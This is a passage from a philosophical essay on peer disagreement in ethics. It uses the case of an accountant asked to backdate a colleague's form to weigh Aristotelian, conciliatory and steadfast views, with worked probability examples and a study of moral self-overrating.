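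Ruth can try to compare herself with Daniel fairly and still go wrong without noticing. Betts argues that unconscious biases so strongly affect how we rate ourselves and others that we should not be confident of identifying peers in disputes about beliefs we cherish. One example is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person colours our view of their particular abilities. Daniel has just called Ruth cruel, so this is a bad time for her to decide how perceptive he is. She would do better to rely on what she thought of his judgement last month.

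### Six kinds of dissenter

Suppose that others at the firm hear about the form and several more people tell Ruth that she is wrong. Aristotle's divisions of character help her decide whom to take seriously, though less than one might expect.

Victor, a sales director, pads his expenses as a matter of policy and thinks that only fools keep accurate records. He tells Ruth to sign. *Aristotle on States of Character* (Saint-Andre, 2023) summarizes Aristotle as holding that a thoroughly corrupted person has no knowledge of the right way to live. An Aristotelian should conclude that Victor is not Ruth's peer on whether to falsify a record, and that his opinion gives her little or no reason to doubt her own. But he may know better than she does whether the auditors will notice the date, and he may offer a good argument, whose merits do not depend on his character.

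Nina is weak-willed. She believes in honest records but gives way whenever someone cries in her office, and she has signed two false dates as a result. Saint-Andre says the weak-willed person has the knowledge that the corrupted one lacks, so Nina's two signatures do not show that her judgement is poor. The timing of Ruth's question matters more. If Nina says, while Martin sits weeping in front of her, that signing is acceptable, she resembles Elga's friend in the heat. If she says the same on a quiet morning a week later, Ruth should take her much more seriously. McDowell would trust her less, because he thinks a weak-willed person's desires cloud her view of what to do. But even a clouded view may be worth something. Elga says he should not defer completely to a drunken weather forecaster, but should not simply ignore her either.

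Scholars disagree most about the self-controlled person. Sam, for example, has always wanted to help colleagues in trouble by adjusting a date, but he has always refused. Now he thinks that Martin's form is a genuine exception. According to *Neither Virtue nor Vice*, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that self-controlled people have practical wisdom because they know what is good, decide on it and do it, even though Aristotle ties practical wisdom to virtue of character. *Neither Virtue nor Vice* argues that the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other major work on ethics, casts doubt on whether they have this knowledge and whether they are rationally committed to a virtuous person's values.

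Ruth does not have to settle this before she listens to Sam. He may be her peer if Callard is right, and even if Callard is wrong, he has identified the honest course many times, which is good evidence that he can do so again. But Ruth should bear in mind that Sam has always wanted to sign such forms, so his opinion that this one is an exception might be wishful thinking. His opinion would be better evidence if he had said that she must refuse, because he would have been judging against his own wishes.

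Tom is a trainee who comes from an honest family and is pleased when the books balance, but he has handled only a dozen forms. Aristotle's advice to heed experienced people implies that Tom should give Ruth's view extra weight and that she need not treat him as a peer on a difficult case. But she should not assume that every difference between them is a disagreement. Arridge argues that what morality requires of people depends partly on how virtuous they are. Heroes often say they had to make their sacrifices, while ordinary people think such sacrifices optional, and Arridge thinks both are right about themselves. Suppose Ruth thinks she would have to resign if the partners ordered her to sign, and Tom thinks *he* would not have to. If Arridge is right, their views don't conflict, and both could be correct.

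Edwin is clever and callous. He agrees that the date must stay as it is, but he thinks Ruth is wrong that she should ask the partners to spare Martin's job. He has read the same file, argues well, has no grudge against Martin and shows no favouritism. On Kelly's definition, he looks like a peer. An Aristotelian should say that he is clever in Aristotle's sense but not wise, because he does not see another person's misfortune as a reason to do anything. His prediction that the partners will refuse may be excellent, but Ruth should give little weight to his view that she owes Martin nothing. She needs evidence of his callousness beyond this disagreement, such as how he treats junior staff, because people who have thought hard about fairness to everyone else sometimes reach conclusions that only sound callous.

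Daniel is the most common kind of person, one who has some virtues and not others. He is kind, and honest about money, but he has never cared much about paperwork. Aristotle holds that virtues in the strict sense come only as a set. Taken literally, this means that neither Daniel nor Ruth is likely to have any of them, and that almost nobody has the authority to hold firm.

### When virtues come apart

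Curzer (2023) thinks Aristotelians should give up this doctrine. He argues that it describes an ideal character, which real people can at best approximate, and that such ideals are unhelpful in theory and harmful as goals. Waggoner (2023), in *The Vices of Virtues*, argues that a person may acquire some virtues and lack others because our basic emotional responses differ in how sensitive they are. For example, someone might wince at every lie but barely notice when a colleague is frightened.

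If Curzer and Waggoner are right, whether Daniel is Ruth's peer depends on the question. Ruth may be the better judge of whether a backdated signature deceives the auditors, even when the payment was proper, and Daniel of what dismissal would do to Martin or whether Ruth's manner of refusing was humiliating. But whether to sign depends on how these matters bear on each other, and neither Ruth nor Daniel has a special talent for judging that. Unless Ruth has other evidence that she is better at judging such conflicts, she should treat Daniel as roughly her equal on the question as a whole.

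An Aristotelian could answer that some questions are about only one virtue. If honesty forbids the false date, a person with a keen sense of honesty is well placed to see it, and Daniel's sympathy, however admirable, doesn't help. This is possible, but they disagree partly about whether honesty settles the matter.

Waggoner argues that a virtuous person's moral perception can produce moral illusions, and that virtue itself can sometimes leave someone with a poorer understanding of morality. Just as an optical illusion can fool healthy eyes, Ruth's twenty years of catching falsified dates might lead her to see fraud in a correction that a less experienced colleague would recognise at once as harmless. Waggoner concludes that a virtuous person can, and sometimes should, defer to someone else's moral testimony. Aristotle's comparison with the healthy palate doesn't cover this possibility, because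 the healthy person in it is the one who tastes correctly.

People who suffer a wrong may also see things that good people in comfortable positions miss. Ruth has never received a formal warning, whereas a clerk who once lost his job over a late form may know that the firm enforces its deadlines against clerks but not against partners. Some of this is information that Ruth can get by asking. But the clerk might also recognise a demand for strict honesty as a way of humiliating junior staff, where Ruth, with the same facts, would see only a sensible rule. He would then have a sensitivity that she lacks, and he may have acquired it by being treated badly rather than by being good.

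Suffering can distort judgement as well. Martin is terrified of losing his income, and Aristotle warned that pain, like pleasure, can make people lose sight of what they should aim at. Ruth therefore has a reason to distrust Martin's opinion that she should sign. She has much less reason to distrust his claim that the partners apply their rules unfairly, especially if other clerks independently say the same.

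### What a dissent is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a worse judge's opinion can matter. Suppose the question is whether it would be wrong to sign, and the two answers are equally probable before anyone considers it. Ruth gets such questions right 90 per cent of the time, though how she could know that is a separate problem. Suppose also that each person's reliability is the same whichever answer is correct, and that one person's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

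If *r* is the probability that Ruth judges correctly, and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the probabilities for the people who disagree with her, then:

odds that Ruth is right = *r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*₁)/*d*₁ × (1 − *d*₂)/*d*₂ × …

Ruth starts with a confidence of 0.9, so her odds of being right are 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time then disagrees with her. There was a 40 per cent chance of his disagreeing if she is right, because he would have to be mistaken, and a 60 per cent chance if she is wrong. His dissent therefore multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and reduces them to 6 to 1. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so her confidence falls from 0.9 to 6/7, or about 0.86.

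| Who disagrees with Ruth | Odds that she is right | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One person who is right 60% of the time | 6 to 1 | about 0.86 |
| Three such people | about 2.67 to 1 | about 0.73 |
| Six such people | about 0.79 to 1 | about 0.44 |
| One equal, who is right 90% of the time | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One person who is right 40% of the time | 13.5 to 1 | about 0.93 |

So Ruth cannot dismiss people merely because she is a better judge than any of them. One mediocre judge who disagrees with her makes little difference, but if six disagree independently, she should think she is more likely wrong than right. Supporters count too. Each one who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies her odds of being right by 1.5, which cancels out one equally reliable dissenter.

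The last row of the table is easy to misuse because it would be convenient for Ruth. She is justified in treating Victor's opposition as a sign that she is right only if he is right less than half the time. If he knew nothing about the question and guessed, he would be right half the time, and his dissent would leave her confidence at 0.9. To do worse, he would have to be drawn towards the wrong answer. That may be true when honesty would cost him money, but it is doubtful when he has nothing to gain.

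All these figures change if the dissenters share a bias. If six people are repeating what one of them said, they count as one person, and Ruth's confidence should be 0.86 rather than 0.44. If all six owe Martin favours and would have told her to sign whatever the truth was, their dissent is no evidence against her view, and she can stay at 0.9. Often she will not know which situation she is in. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the six judged independently and that they all followed one person who is right 60 per cent of the time. Her confidence should then be about 0.85, close to the figure for one dissenter, because six independent judges of that quality would seldom all give the same answer, so their unanimity suggests that they followed someone. Elga acknowledges in a note that the weight of many peers depends on how independently they reached their conclusions. Ruth must also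 consider how independently her supporters judged, since they may all have learned their scruples from the same head of audit.

Shared influences also explain why opinion polls settle so little. If 100 independent people, each right 60 per cent of the time, split 60 to 40 on a question, then by the formula the majority is almost certainly right. Yet Cosker-Rowland treats even a 60 to 40 split among peers as a reason to suspend belief, other things being equal. On a subject like abortion, suspending belief is far more sensible than trusting the majority, since people get many of their opinions from the same churches, parties and families.

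A good overall record can mislead Ruth too. Suppose she faces 100 moral questions at work, 80 of them easy and 20 hard. If she gets all the easy ones and half of the hard ones right, she is right 90 per cent of the time. But if Daniel also gets the easy ones right, they will disagree only about the hard ones, and she is right about only half of those. She should therefore consider how often she is right about questions like Martin's form.

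Finally, the weight of a dissent depends on which questions the dissenter gets wrong. Suppose Ruth is wrong about 10 questions in 100, and the former clerk is right about 60, including all 10 that she gets wrong. Of the other 90, he is right about 50 and wrong about 40. They disagree 50 times, and Ruth is right in 40 of those cases, so his dissent should lower her confidence to 0.8 rather than 0.86. Suppose instead that the dissenter is another accountant, who is also right about 60 questions but misses all 10 that Ruth misses. They disagree 30 times, and she is right every time, so his dissent should not lower her confidence at all. The clerk may therefore be more useful than a colleague who thinks as Ruth does in helping her find out whether she has made a mistake about Martin.

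## Whether the disagreement itself may count against the other person

So far Ruth has judged Daniel by what she knows of him apart from this disagreement, such as his views on bribery and his indifference to paperwork. But Daniel also thinks she should put a false date on a form. If Ruth is sure that this would be wrong, she might conclude that he is a poor judge of honesty and that she can disregard his opinion.

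### Independence

Philosophers who hold conciliatory views usually deny that the disagreement itself may count against the other person. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen calls the principle behind this view Independence. It says that when someone decides whether to change her mind by assessing how far to trust a dissenter, she must not rely on the reasoning behind the disputed belief. Vavova adds that she must not rely on the belief itself.

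Without such a principle, Christensen argues, anyone could dismiss a dissenter by repeating the disputed belief. A man who rejects a diagnosis could reason that he is not ill, so his doctors are wrong, so their opinion gives him no reason to doubt. He could dismiss any number of specialists this way while admitting that they usually know better than he does. Both sides of the debate agree that bias, tiredness and drink affect how much a dissenter's opinion counts. According to Christensen, they disagree about whether one's own reasoning about the disputed question may count as well.

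Independence is a difficulty for Aristotelians. Their argument for holding firm depends on Ruth having a sensitivity that Daniel lacks, and her best evidence that he lacks it may be that he cannot see what is wrong with the false date. Once she sets aside her belief that it is wrong, she is left only with the fact that they disagree, which would be equally good evidence that she is the one who lacks the sensitivity.

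Ruth can look for evidence elsewhere in Daniel's life, but how she judges it may depend on the same disagreement. Suppose Daniel once wrote a glowing reference for a colleague the firm had fired for incompetence. Ruth thinks that was dishonest, and Daniel thinks it was kind. If she holds the reference against him because she believes records must be true whoever they hurt, she is relying on the reasoning he disputes.

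Christensen thinks that a person assessing someone who disagrees with her must set aside more than her conclusion. Otherwise a diner could say, "Our shares before rounding are $42.87, so $45 can't be right", which is just as unfair to her friend as insisting on $43. But someone who had to set aside everything that supports her belief, even indirectly, might have nothing left with which to assess anybody. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the steps that the other person disputes. Ruth may then use the facts that the date is false and that auditors will rely on it, because Daniel accepts them, but not her view of whether those facts matter more than Martin's job, because he disputes it.

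The phrase "the reasoning behind your initial belief" is also ambiguous. Brauer points out in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that it could mean one particular episode of thinking or any reasoning of that type. If it means the episode, Ruth could think the matter through again on Wednesday morning and use the result, but if it means the type, she couldn't use the same argument even after working through it again.

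Independence does allow some disagreements to count against the other person. Christensen imagines a diner who works out her share of the bill on paper, checks it repeatedly with a reliable calculator and gets $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says $45. Many people think she should hardly lose any confidence. Christensen agrees, but his reasons don't rely on her sum, and she could have worked them out before the bill arrived. Two people using such a reliable method would almost never get different answers, so something odd has probably happened. One of them may be joking, lying or hallucinating, and she can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for her friend.

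If a colleague told Ruth that there was nothing wrong with burning down the office for fun, she could suspect a joke on the same grounds. She doesn't have those grounds with Daniel, because sensible people often disagree sincerely about forms like Martin's. But if she now wants to hold Daniel's indifference to paperwork against him, she can still use the idea of reasoning in advance and ask whether she would have done so before she knew which side he would take.

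### A test for the replies

Suppose Ruth is right about the form and Daniel is wrong. They are equally sure, and each tells a friend, "I can see what decency requires here, and anyone who misses it is a poor judge of such things." A defence of firmness should justify Ruth's firmness more than Daniel's, or it only defends feeling certain. It also matters whether Ruth and Daniel could find out whose firmness it better justifies.

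Under Independence, neither person can dismiss the other merely by restating the disputed belief, as each could without it. Kelly thinks conciliatory views therefore treat people like Ruth and Daniel too much alike. In an example that Christensen adapts from him, two peers, Right and Wrong, have evidence that supports 20 per cent confidence in some claim, but only Right is 20 per cent confident, while Wrong is 80 per cent confident. On the equal weight view, as Kelly understands it, both should move to 50 per cent. Kelly finds it implausible that both should have to change their confidence by the same amount when only Wrong misjudged the evidence.

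Christensen replies that the disagreement gives them both reason to make equal changes, but that the original evidence gave Wrong a further reason to change. Right judged that evidence correctly and then responded properly to a misleading sign that she had made a mistake. Her 50 per cent is therefore rational, while Wrong's is not fully rational. Neither could detect this difference, since each remembers judging the evidence carefully. The difference also doesn't give Ruth what the Aristotelian promised her, because she would have reasoned better than Daniel but still lost her confidence.

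### Ann and Beth

Elga claims that moral opponents are seldom peers. His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are important in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions.

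Elga requires Ann to set aside her reasoning about abortion, but not her views on the related questions. She can therefore think that if they disagreed about abortion, Beth would probably be mistaken. Beth can think the same about Ann. Neither counts the other as a peer, so neither has to give the other's opinion equal weight. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough about related matters, Beth's dissent should even make Ann more confident.

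One might object that Ann can't assume she is right about souls and infants, since Beth disputes those views too, and that Ann should treat the whole cluster as one large question. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside that much of her moral and political outlook, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Similarly, we can say what we think of Jennifer Lopez if we set aside the tabloid reports, but not if we set aside our belief that the Earth exists. Ann can't use Beth's talent for mathematics to judge her reliability either, because Ann's opinions about which talents go with good moral judgement are part of the outlook she has set aside.

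Christensen is not convinced, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, and this might support a rough estimate of Beth's reliability. He also notices that the pressure to give way seems to weaken gradually as a disagreement spreads to more topics. A gradual change is hard to explain by saying that at some point there stops being a fact of the matter.

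A more practical worry is that Elga's view encourages people to surround themselves with like-minded people. *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2024) argues that choosing peers by their related beliefs ends up justifying dogmatism. Elga anticipates the charge that he recommends an "ostrich-like policy". He replies that everybody should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view concerns only how far disagreement itself should move us. He adds that few people agree with their political allies about everything, so even allies will often give one another reason for doubt.

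Both replies are fair, but someone who has decided that her opponents are poor judges has less incentive to examine their arguments. *Persistent disagreement* similarly argues that when experts easily dismiss each other's opinions, their disagreement gives them no reason to re-examine their own positions or look for better evidence. The effect can also build up. If Ann moves a little further from the centre, the friends who do not follow her will seem slightly worse judges, and their objections will count for less when she considers moving again. After ten years, she may find that everyone she regards as a peer agrees with her, and take this as a sign that she is right.

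Ruth cannot easily use Elga's defence, because she and Daniel agree about so much else. If they had quarrelled for years about references, sick notes and expense claims, each could discount the other's view of the form on the same grounds. Elga's defence would then protect Daniel as well as Ruth, even though he is wrong, and without an agreed record of past mistakes they could not tell which of them deserved it.

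### When people disagree about nearly everything

Vavova also defends the conciliatory view, but she does not let Ann count Beth's opinions on other disputed questions against her. She argues that Independence limits the case for trusting an opponent as well as the case for dismissing her. The more of my beliefs I set aside to avoid dismissing you unfairly, the fewer I have left to show that you are as likely as I am to be right.

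Suppose someone tells me that the world will end tomorrow because a clairvoyant saw it in the tea leaves. To assess him fairly, I have to set aside my view about tomorrow, my view that tea leaves are poor evidence, and perhaps my preference for science over magic. That leaves me little or no reason either to dismiss him or to treat him as a peer. Vavova compares this to knowing only that two people have radically different views of the world. We would have no reason to be confident that they are equally likely to be right about anything.

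Vavova applies this to three people who disagree with you about abortion. One shares all your other moral opinions, another belongs to the opposite political camp, and the third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every moral question. The first person's disagreement should trouble you most, because you have plenty of common ground for judging her reliable. You have no common ground with Clarisse, so on Vavova's view you have no good reason to think her a peer.

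Whether this works depends on what people should do when they have no independent evidence either way. Under King's principle, introduced earlier, they should lose confidence. Vavova and Christensen think people need to lose confidence only to the extent that they have good reason to consider the other person at least roughly as well placed to judge. Vavova tests King's principle on Zelda, who disagrees with us about everything. Because we share no common ground with her, we could give no independent reason for thinking ourselves more reliable, so the principle would require us to doubt all our beliefs at once. That would turn a problem about disagreement into general scepticism. Christensen makes the same point with a man in a foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight.

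On Vavova's account, when you lack independent evidence, the conciliatory view neither requires you to doubt yourself nor permits you to count the other person as inferior. She does not claim that you may ignore Clarisse. What you may believe then depends on the rest of the correct theory of rationality, which nobody has fully worked out. She admits that carrying on as before can look like "a kind of epistemic narcissism", but she thinks that yielding to this worry would mean conceding to the sceptic.

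On her account, then, conciliation requires serious doubt only about questions that divide people who agree about much else. Ruth and Daniel are in that position, so Daniel's dissent should trouble Ruth far more than Victor's, the sales director who despises accurate records, and this seems right.

Vavova's view also has less comfortable results. Imagine a landowner in a slave society whose neighbours share nearly all his moral opinions, and an abolitionist who rejects most of them. If a neighbour disagrees with him about how long slaves should work, the landowner has good reason for doubt. If the abolitionist tells him that nobody should own slaves, the disagreement gives him much less reason for doubt. Vavova could reply that the suffering he sees every day should make him doubt himself anyway. That is true, but he would have had this reason for doubt even if the abolitionist had never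 spoken to him.

So Vavova's reply depends on whether a disagreement is deep or shallow, which people can often tell, and not on who is right. As things stand, it implies that Ruth and Daniel should both become less sure, and if their disagreement went deep enough, it would leave them both without an answer.

### Setiya on evidence

Setiya thinks an adequate theory should favour the person who is right. Besides the murderous community described earlier, he imagines a stranger who agrees with you about everything except ethics and thinks, for example, that we should be utterly selfish. Vavova quotes Setiya as saying that we should not "defer to moral monsters but condemn them". She replies, as Cosker-Rowland did about the community, that we have no reason to think such people are our peers. Setiya thinks instead that the stranger is wrong to believe what he does on the evidence, however coherent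 his beliefs are.

According to Kurth's (2013) review of *Knowing Right from Wrong*, Setiya argues that the evidence for moral beliefs ultimately consists of non-moral facts. He does so to avoid what he calls epistemic egoism, which is assuming, without grounds, that one is more reliable than another person. Many philosophers think that moral beliefs are justified when they fit together well, but the stranger's beliefs may fit together perfectly, so a person who relied on coherence could dismiss them only by making that assumption.

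His argument starts from the widely held idea that moral features depend on non-moral ones:

If an act is wrong, it has some non-moral features *N* that make it wrong, and necessarily any act with features *N* is wrong.

Evidence that an act has those features is therefore evidence that it is wrong. For Martin's form, *N* might include that the date is false, that auditors will rely on it, and that Martin will lose his job without it. If any act with all these features is wrong, then the facts support Ruth's belief and count against Daniel's, even though both of them know all the facts. Ruth does not need to be able to state the general connection, which fits McDowell's view that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person sees.

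Setiya concludes that justification in ethics is "biased toward the truth". On this view, Ruth and Daniel have the same evidence, but it supports only her belief, so she is better placed than he is. This reply separates them more clearly than the earlier ones. But Daniel also believes that the facts, including Martin's children and the harmlessness of the payment, are on his side. If he checked his belief against what he takes the evidence to show, he would find nothing wrong.

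Machuca (2014), in another review of the book, therefore accuses Setiya of begging the question, because the two sides dispute which moral belief the non-moral facts support. Setiya does not claim that the evidence could persuade those who disagree. The theory is a reasonable defence of Ruth, since people can have good evidence that convinces nobody else, but she cannot use it to show that she is the one with good evidence.

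Kurth raises a related difficulty for people who cite the truth of their moral beliefs to prove that they are reliable. The philosopher Sharon Street compares them to someone who claims to have won a lottery merely because she has a ticket. Setiya answers that his moral beliefs rest on non-moral facts, so he is not simply appealing to the beliefs themselves. Kurth replies that these facts support a moral belief only if a general connection between the two is justified. Setiya's defence of such connections depends on the hope that humans are naturally disposed to believe moral truths, and Kurth thinks this defence leaves too much unexplained.

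Kurth also asks what sort of knowledge this would be, given that Setiya distinguishes it from science, mathematics and sense perception. Setiya suggests that our emotions may help explain how we grasp moral truths, but Kurth asks why we should think emotions are reliable enough. An Aristotelian could answer that a good upbringing makes them reliable, but Ruth and Daniel would then have to work out which of them had been brought up well.

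Finally, Kurth questions whether epistemic egoism is so bad. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks we cannot judge how to live without some deference to ourselves. If Gibbard is right, Ruth may not need better evidence than Daniel to favour her own view.

### Trusting one's own view

Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, defends an asymmetry of this kind. The "demons" are influences such as culture or upbringing that could lead people into moral error without their noticing. He argues that people can still rationally have a basic trust in their own moral intuitions that they need not have in anyone else's. Ruth's sense that the false date is wrong can lead her directly to a belief. Daniel's contrary sense can affect what she believes only through her beliefs about him, such as how reliable he is. Wedgwood thinks this difference matters because rationality depends on what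 goes on in a person's own mind.

*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* turns this argument around. We trust our own moral intuitions without first collecting evidence that they are reliable, so the paper argues that we must trust other people's in the same way. If two people's intuitions conflict and nothing else explains the disagreement, both should suspend judgement. This argument depends largely on whether "because it is mine" can be a good reason for trust. That reason plausibly explains why Ruth has to start from her own intuitions, since she has no others to start from, but it is less clear why she should keep favouring them once she knows about Daniel's.

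Elga also argues against giving one's own opinion extra weight. Suppose two friends who seem equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won in each of 100 races. If each is entitled to be 70 per cent confident of being right about each race, each can expect to have been right about roughly 70 of them. Each could then conclude, without learning any of the results, that the other is a worse judge. Elga thinks this is absurd.

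Kelly replies that repeated disagreement can justify such a conclusion. If a stranger in a seminar contradicts you about one claim after another, you can reasonably stop trusting him. Christensen agrees, but shows that this is compatible with Independence. Suppose your almanac is right 98 per cent of the time, and so are 99 per cent of other people's. The remaining 1 per cent come from a publisher who does no research, and are right only 1 per cent of the time. You are certain that yours is not one of these. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on a single yes-or-no question, your confidence in your answer should fall to about 60 per cent, assuming that the books err independently. If it contradicts yours on 17 unrelated questions in a row, his is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and you can go back to trusting your own, including on the first question.

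A long series of disagreements can count against another person, provided you had better reason from the start to trust yourself than a stranger. But the disagreements have to be largely independent, and moral disagreements seldom are. Ten quarrels between Ruth and Daniel about records might all stem from one disagreement about how much honesty matters. The same reasoning would also lead someone who was equally certain of a bad almanac to distrust people who disagreed with it.

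Enoch (2010), in *Not Just a Truthometer*, challenges Independence. A "truthometer" would be a device with a certain chance of giving the right answer. If two equally reliable thermometers differ, we have no reason to prefer either. Enoch argues that we cannot treat ourselves merely as truthometers, because we have to decide what is true from our own point of view. When Ruth concludes that the false date is wrong, she is thinking about the form, not taking a reading from herself as if she were an instrument. From her point of view, Daniel has just made a mistake, and that gives her some reason to trust him less. Her reason is that the false date is wrong, not that she *believes* it is. Marušić and White similarly worry that the equal weight view alienates people from their own judgement.

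Enoch is right that Ruth can only decide whom to trust from her own point of view. But people can allow for their own unreliability without abandoning their point of view. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that impairs algebra without making people feel confused. Someone who might have taken the drug should be less sure of his answers, even when the algebra looks perfectly clear to him. Christensen argues that anyone who takes such a possibility seriously has to set aside, at least partly, the reasoning that may have gone wrong.

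Neither Wedgwood nor Enoch gives Ruth an advantage she could identify. Daniel may trust his intuitions as much as she trusts hers, and on Wedgwood's view he may be just as rational, since his error could come from an upbringing whose effects he cannot detect. He can also follow Enoch's reasoning from his own starting point, that refusing is cruel, and conclude that Ruth has made a mistake. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how well founded his starting point was, so Enoch's argument distinguishes Daniel from Ruth only if one of them had a better founded starting point.

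One candidate is knowledge. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, suggests that a person knows something when her belief is safe from error, meaning she does not believe anything false in cases very like her own. He considers the objection that we cannot know slavery is wrong because we would have accepted it if we had grown up in a society that did. He replies that we would also have believed the Earth is flat if we had grown up among flat-earthers, yet we know it is round. In his view, both societies are too remote from our actual situation to undermine our knowledge.

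If Ruth's belief about the form is safe, she knows something that Daniel does not. But Daniel's conviction could feel exactly like hers, since Williamson accepts that, from the inside, a wholehearted conviction that fits a person's other beliefs "may be as good as belief gets". Ruth can partly test whether her belief is safe by asking whether she would have judged otherwise if Martin had been a friend, or if she had been less tired. If she easily would have, her belief is not safe, even if it is true. Otherwise, she has removed one reason for doubt but has not shown that she is right. Daniel might pass the same test, because people can make the same mistake about every form they see.

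## Judging one's own virtue without vanity

Ruth could answer Daniel more easily if she knew she had the good character that Aristotelians rely on. But to claim it she would have to judge herself, and a vain person would judge herself just as favourably. Aristotle thought people could go wrong by claiming too little as well as too much.

### Greatness of soul

In Book 4, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes greatness of soul (*megalopsychia*), also translated as magnanimity or proper pride. A great-souled person thinks himself worthy of great things and is worthy of them. A vain person thinks the same of himself but is mistaken. An unduly humble person thinks he deserves less than he does, whether he deserves much or little. Someone who deserves little and knows it is temperate but not great-souled, because greatness of soul requires both great merit and an accurate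 estimate of it (1123b1–15). The merit has to be moral, since Aristotle says the great-souled person must be good in the highest degree and calls greatness of soul "a sort of crown of the virtues" (1123b26–1124a4).

Aristotle is writing about claims to honour, but people also make claims about their own judgement. Ruth makes one whenever she expects her opinion to count for more than Daniel's. If she judges such matters exceptionally well and relies on her judgement accordingly, she resembles the great-souled person. If she only thinks she judges them that well, she is vain. If she were unduly humble, she would sign the form because she could not believe she had noticed something a man as clever as Daniel had missed.

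Aristotle would advise against rating one's own virtue low just to be safe. He says that unduly humble people hold back from noble actions because they think themselves unworthy, and he considers undue humility more common and worse than vanity (1125a19–34).

The great-souled person and the vain one have the same opinion of themselves. Aristotle says that vain people attempt honourable undertakings beyond their worth and "then are found out" (1125a28–29). A vain general is found out when he loses the battle, but no comparable event would expose Ruth if she were wrong about the form. Aristotle also notes that rich and powerful people who lack virtue imitate the great-souled person's contempt for others. He calls the great-souled person's contempt just because that person "thinks truly", and calls theirs random (1124b1–6). This doesn't help someone who wonders whether she thinks truly.

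Some of the great-souled person's habits would also make him a poor judge of himself. He remembers the help he has given but not the help he has received, because receiving help is a mark of inferiority (1124b9–15). If Ruth remembered every colleague she had corrected and forgot everyone who had corrected her, she would have too high an opinion of her record.

A person can be vain about their judgement and still have good manners. In *Arrogance and Deep Disagreement*, Aberdein reports the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini's distinction between haughtiness, which is disrespect for other speakers, and arrogance, which is treating the fact that a claim is one's own as a guarantee that it is correct. Arrogance in this sense suits an umpire, whose decision settles the matter. Ruth could be courteous to Daniel all evening and still be arrogant in this way, if she counted the fact that she had thought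 the matter through as a further reason against signing, in addition to the false date.

In *Book 7*, chapter 8, Aristotle explains why looking inward may not help. "Vice is unconscious of itself", he writes, but weakness of will is not (1150b35–36). The weak-willed person tends to regret what he has done, while the intemperate person has no regrets because he did what he had decided to do and still thinks it right. Aristotle compares vice to a continuous disease such as consumption, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes and goes.

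A clear conscience is therefore some evidence that Ruth is not weak-willed, but she cannot infer from it whether she is virtuous or vicious, since neither kind of person regrets acting on her principles. Aristotle's remark is about thoroughly bad people, and Ruth surely isn't one. But people can miss smaller faults in the same way. For example, a harsh person usually thinks she has high standards.

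### What feeling sure is worth

Some invented numbers show how little a person learns from feeling sure of her own virtue. Suppose that 10 per cent of people have the virtue in question, and that 90 per cent of them feel sure they have it. Suppose also that 70 per cent of everyone else feels equally sure. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have the virtue and 90 of those feel sure. Of the 900 who lack it, 630 feel sure. So 720 people feel sure, and only 90 of them are right:

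*P*(virtuous | feels sure) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125

In this example, feeling sure raises the probability that a person has the virtue from 10 per cent to only 12.5 per cent, because people who lack the virtue feel sure nearly as often as people who have it. If only 10 per cent of those who lack it felt sure, the probability would rise to 50 per cent.

The result also depends on how common the virtue is. If half of all people had it, someone who felt sure she had it would have about a 56 per cent chance of being right, up only slightly from the 50 per cent chance she would have had regardless of how she felt.

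The 90 per cent figure may also be too high, because McDowell expects self-aware people to be slow to feel confident. If only half of virtuous people felt sure of their virtue, and 70 per cent of people who aren't virtuous did too, the probability that someone who felt sure was virtuous would fall to about 7 per cent, and her confidence would be evidence against her virtue.

People without the virtue often judge correctly, so Ruth's chance of being right about Martin's form can be much higher than her 12.5 per cent chance of having the virtue. Suppose that virtuous people get cases like this right 95 per cent of the time and everyone else 65 per cent. Ruth's chance of being right is then 68 per cent before she considers how sure she feels of her virtue, and 68.75 per cent afterwards. Feeling sure of her own honesty should therefore make almost no difference to how confident she is about the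 form.

### How people rate their own morality

The 70 per cent figure was invented, but psychologists have evidence that most people think well of their own morals. For *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) recruited 308 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and analysed the answers of 270. Participants rated how well 30 traits, ten each for morality, competence and sociability, described themselves and the average person on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how desirable each trait was. On average, they rated themselves 6.1 for being trustworthy and the average person 4.3. For being deceptive, they rated themselves 2.1 and the average person 3.3.

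A gap like this is sometimes reasonable, because we know less about strangers than about ourselves and it can be sensible to rate them nearer the middle of the scale. To estimate how much of the gap each person could justify, Tappin and McKay measured how closely that person's self-ratings resembled the group's average self-ratings. When they are close, a person's own traits are a good guide to other people's, and she has little reason to rate the average person much lower.

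The resemblance was very close for moral traits because nearly everyone claimed to be honest and fair. With each extra point of desirability, people's ratings of themselves rose by 0.76 points on average, while their ratings of the average person rose by only 0.21. Given how cautiously they rated the average person, they could have justified a rise of 0.25 in their self-ratings, which explains hardly any of the gap. By this measure, 90 per cent of participants irrationally inflated their moral traits, compared with 81 per cent for competence and 50 per cent for sociability. The sociability figure is about what one would expect by chance if people had no bias.

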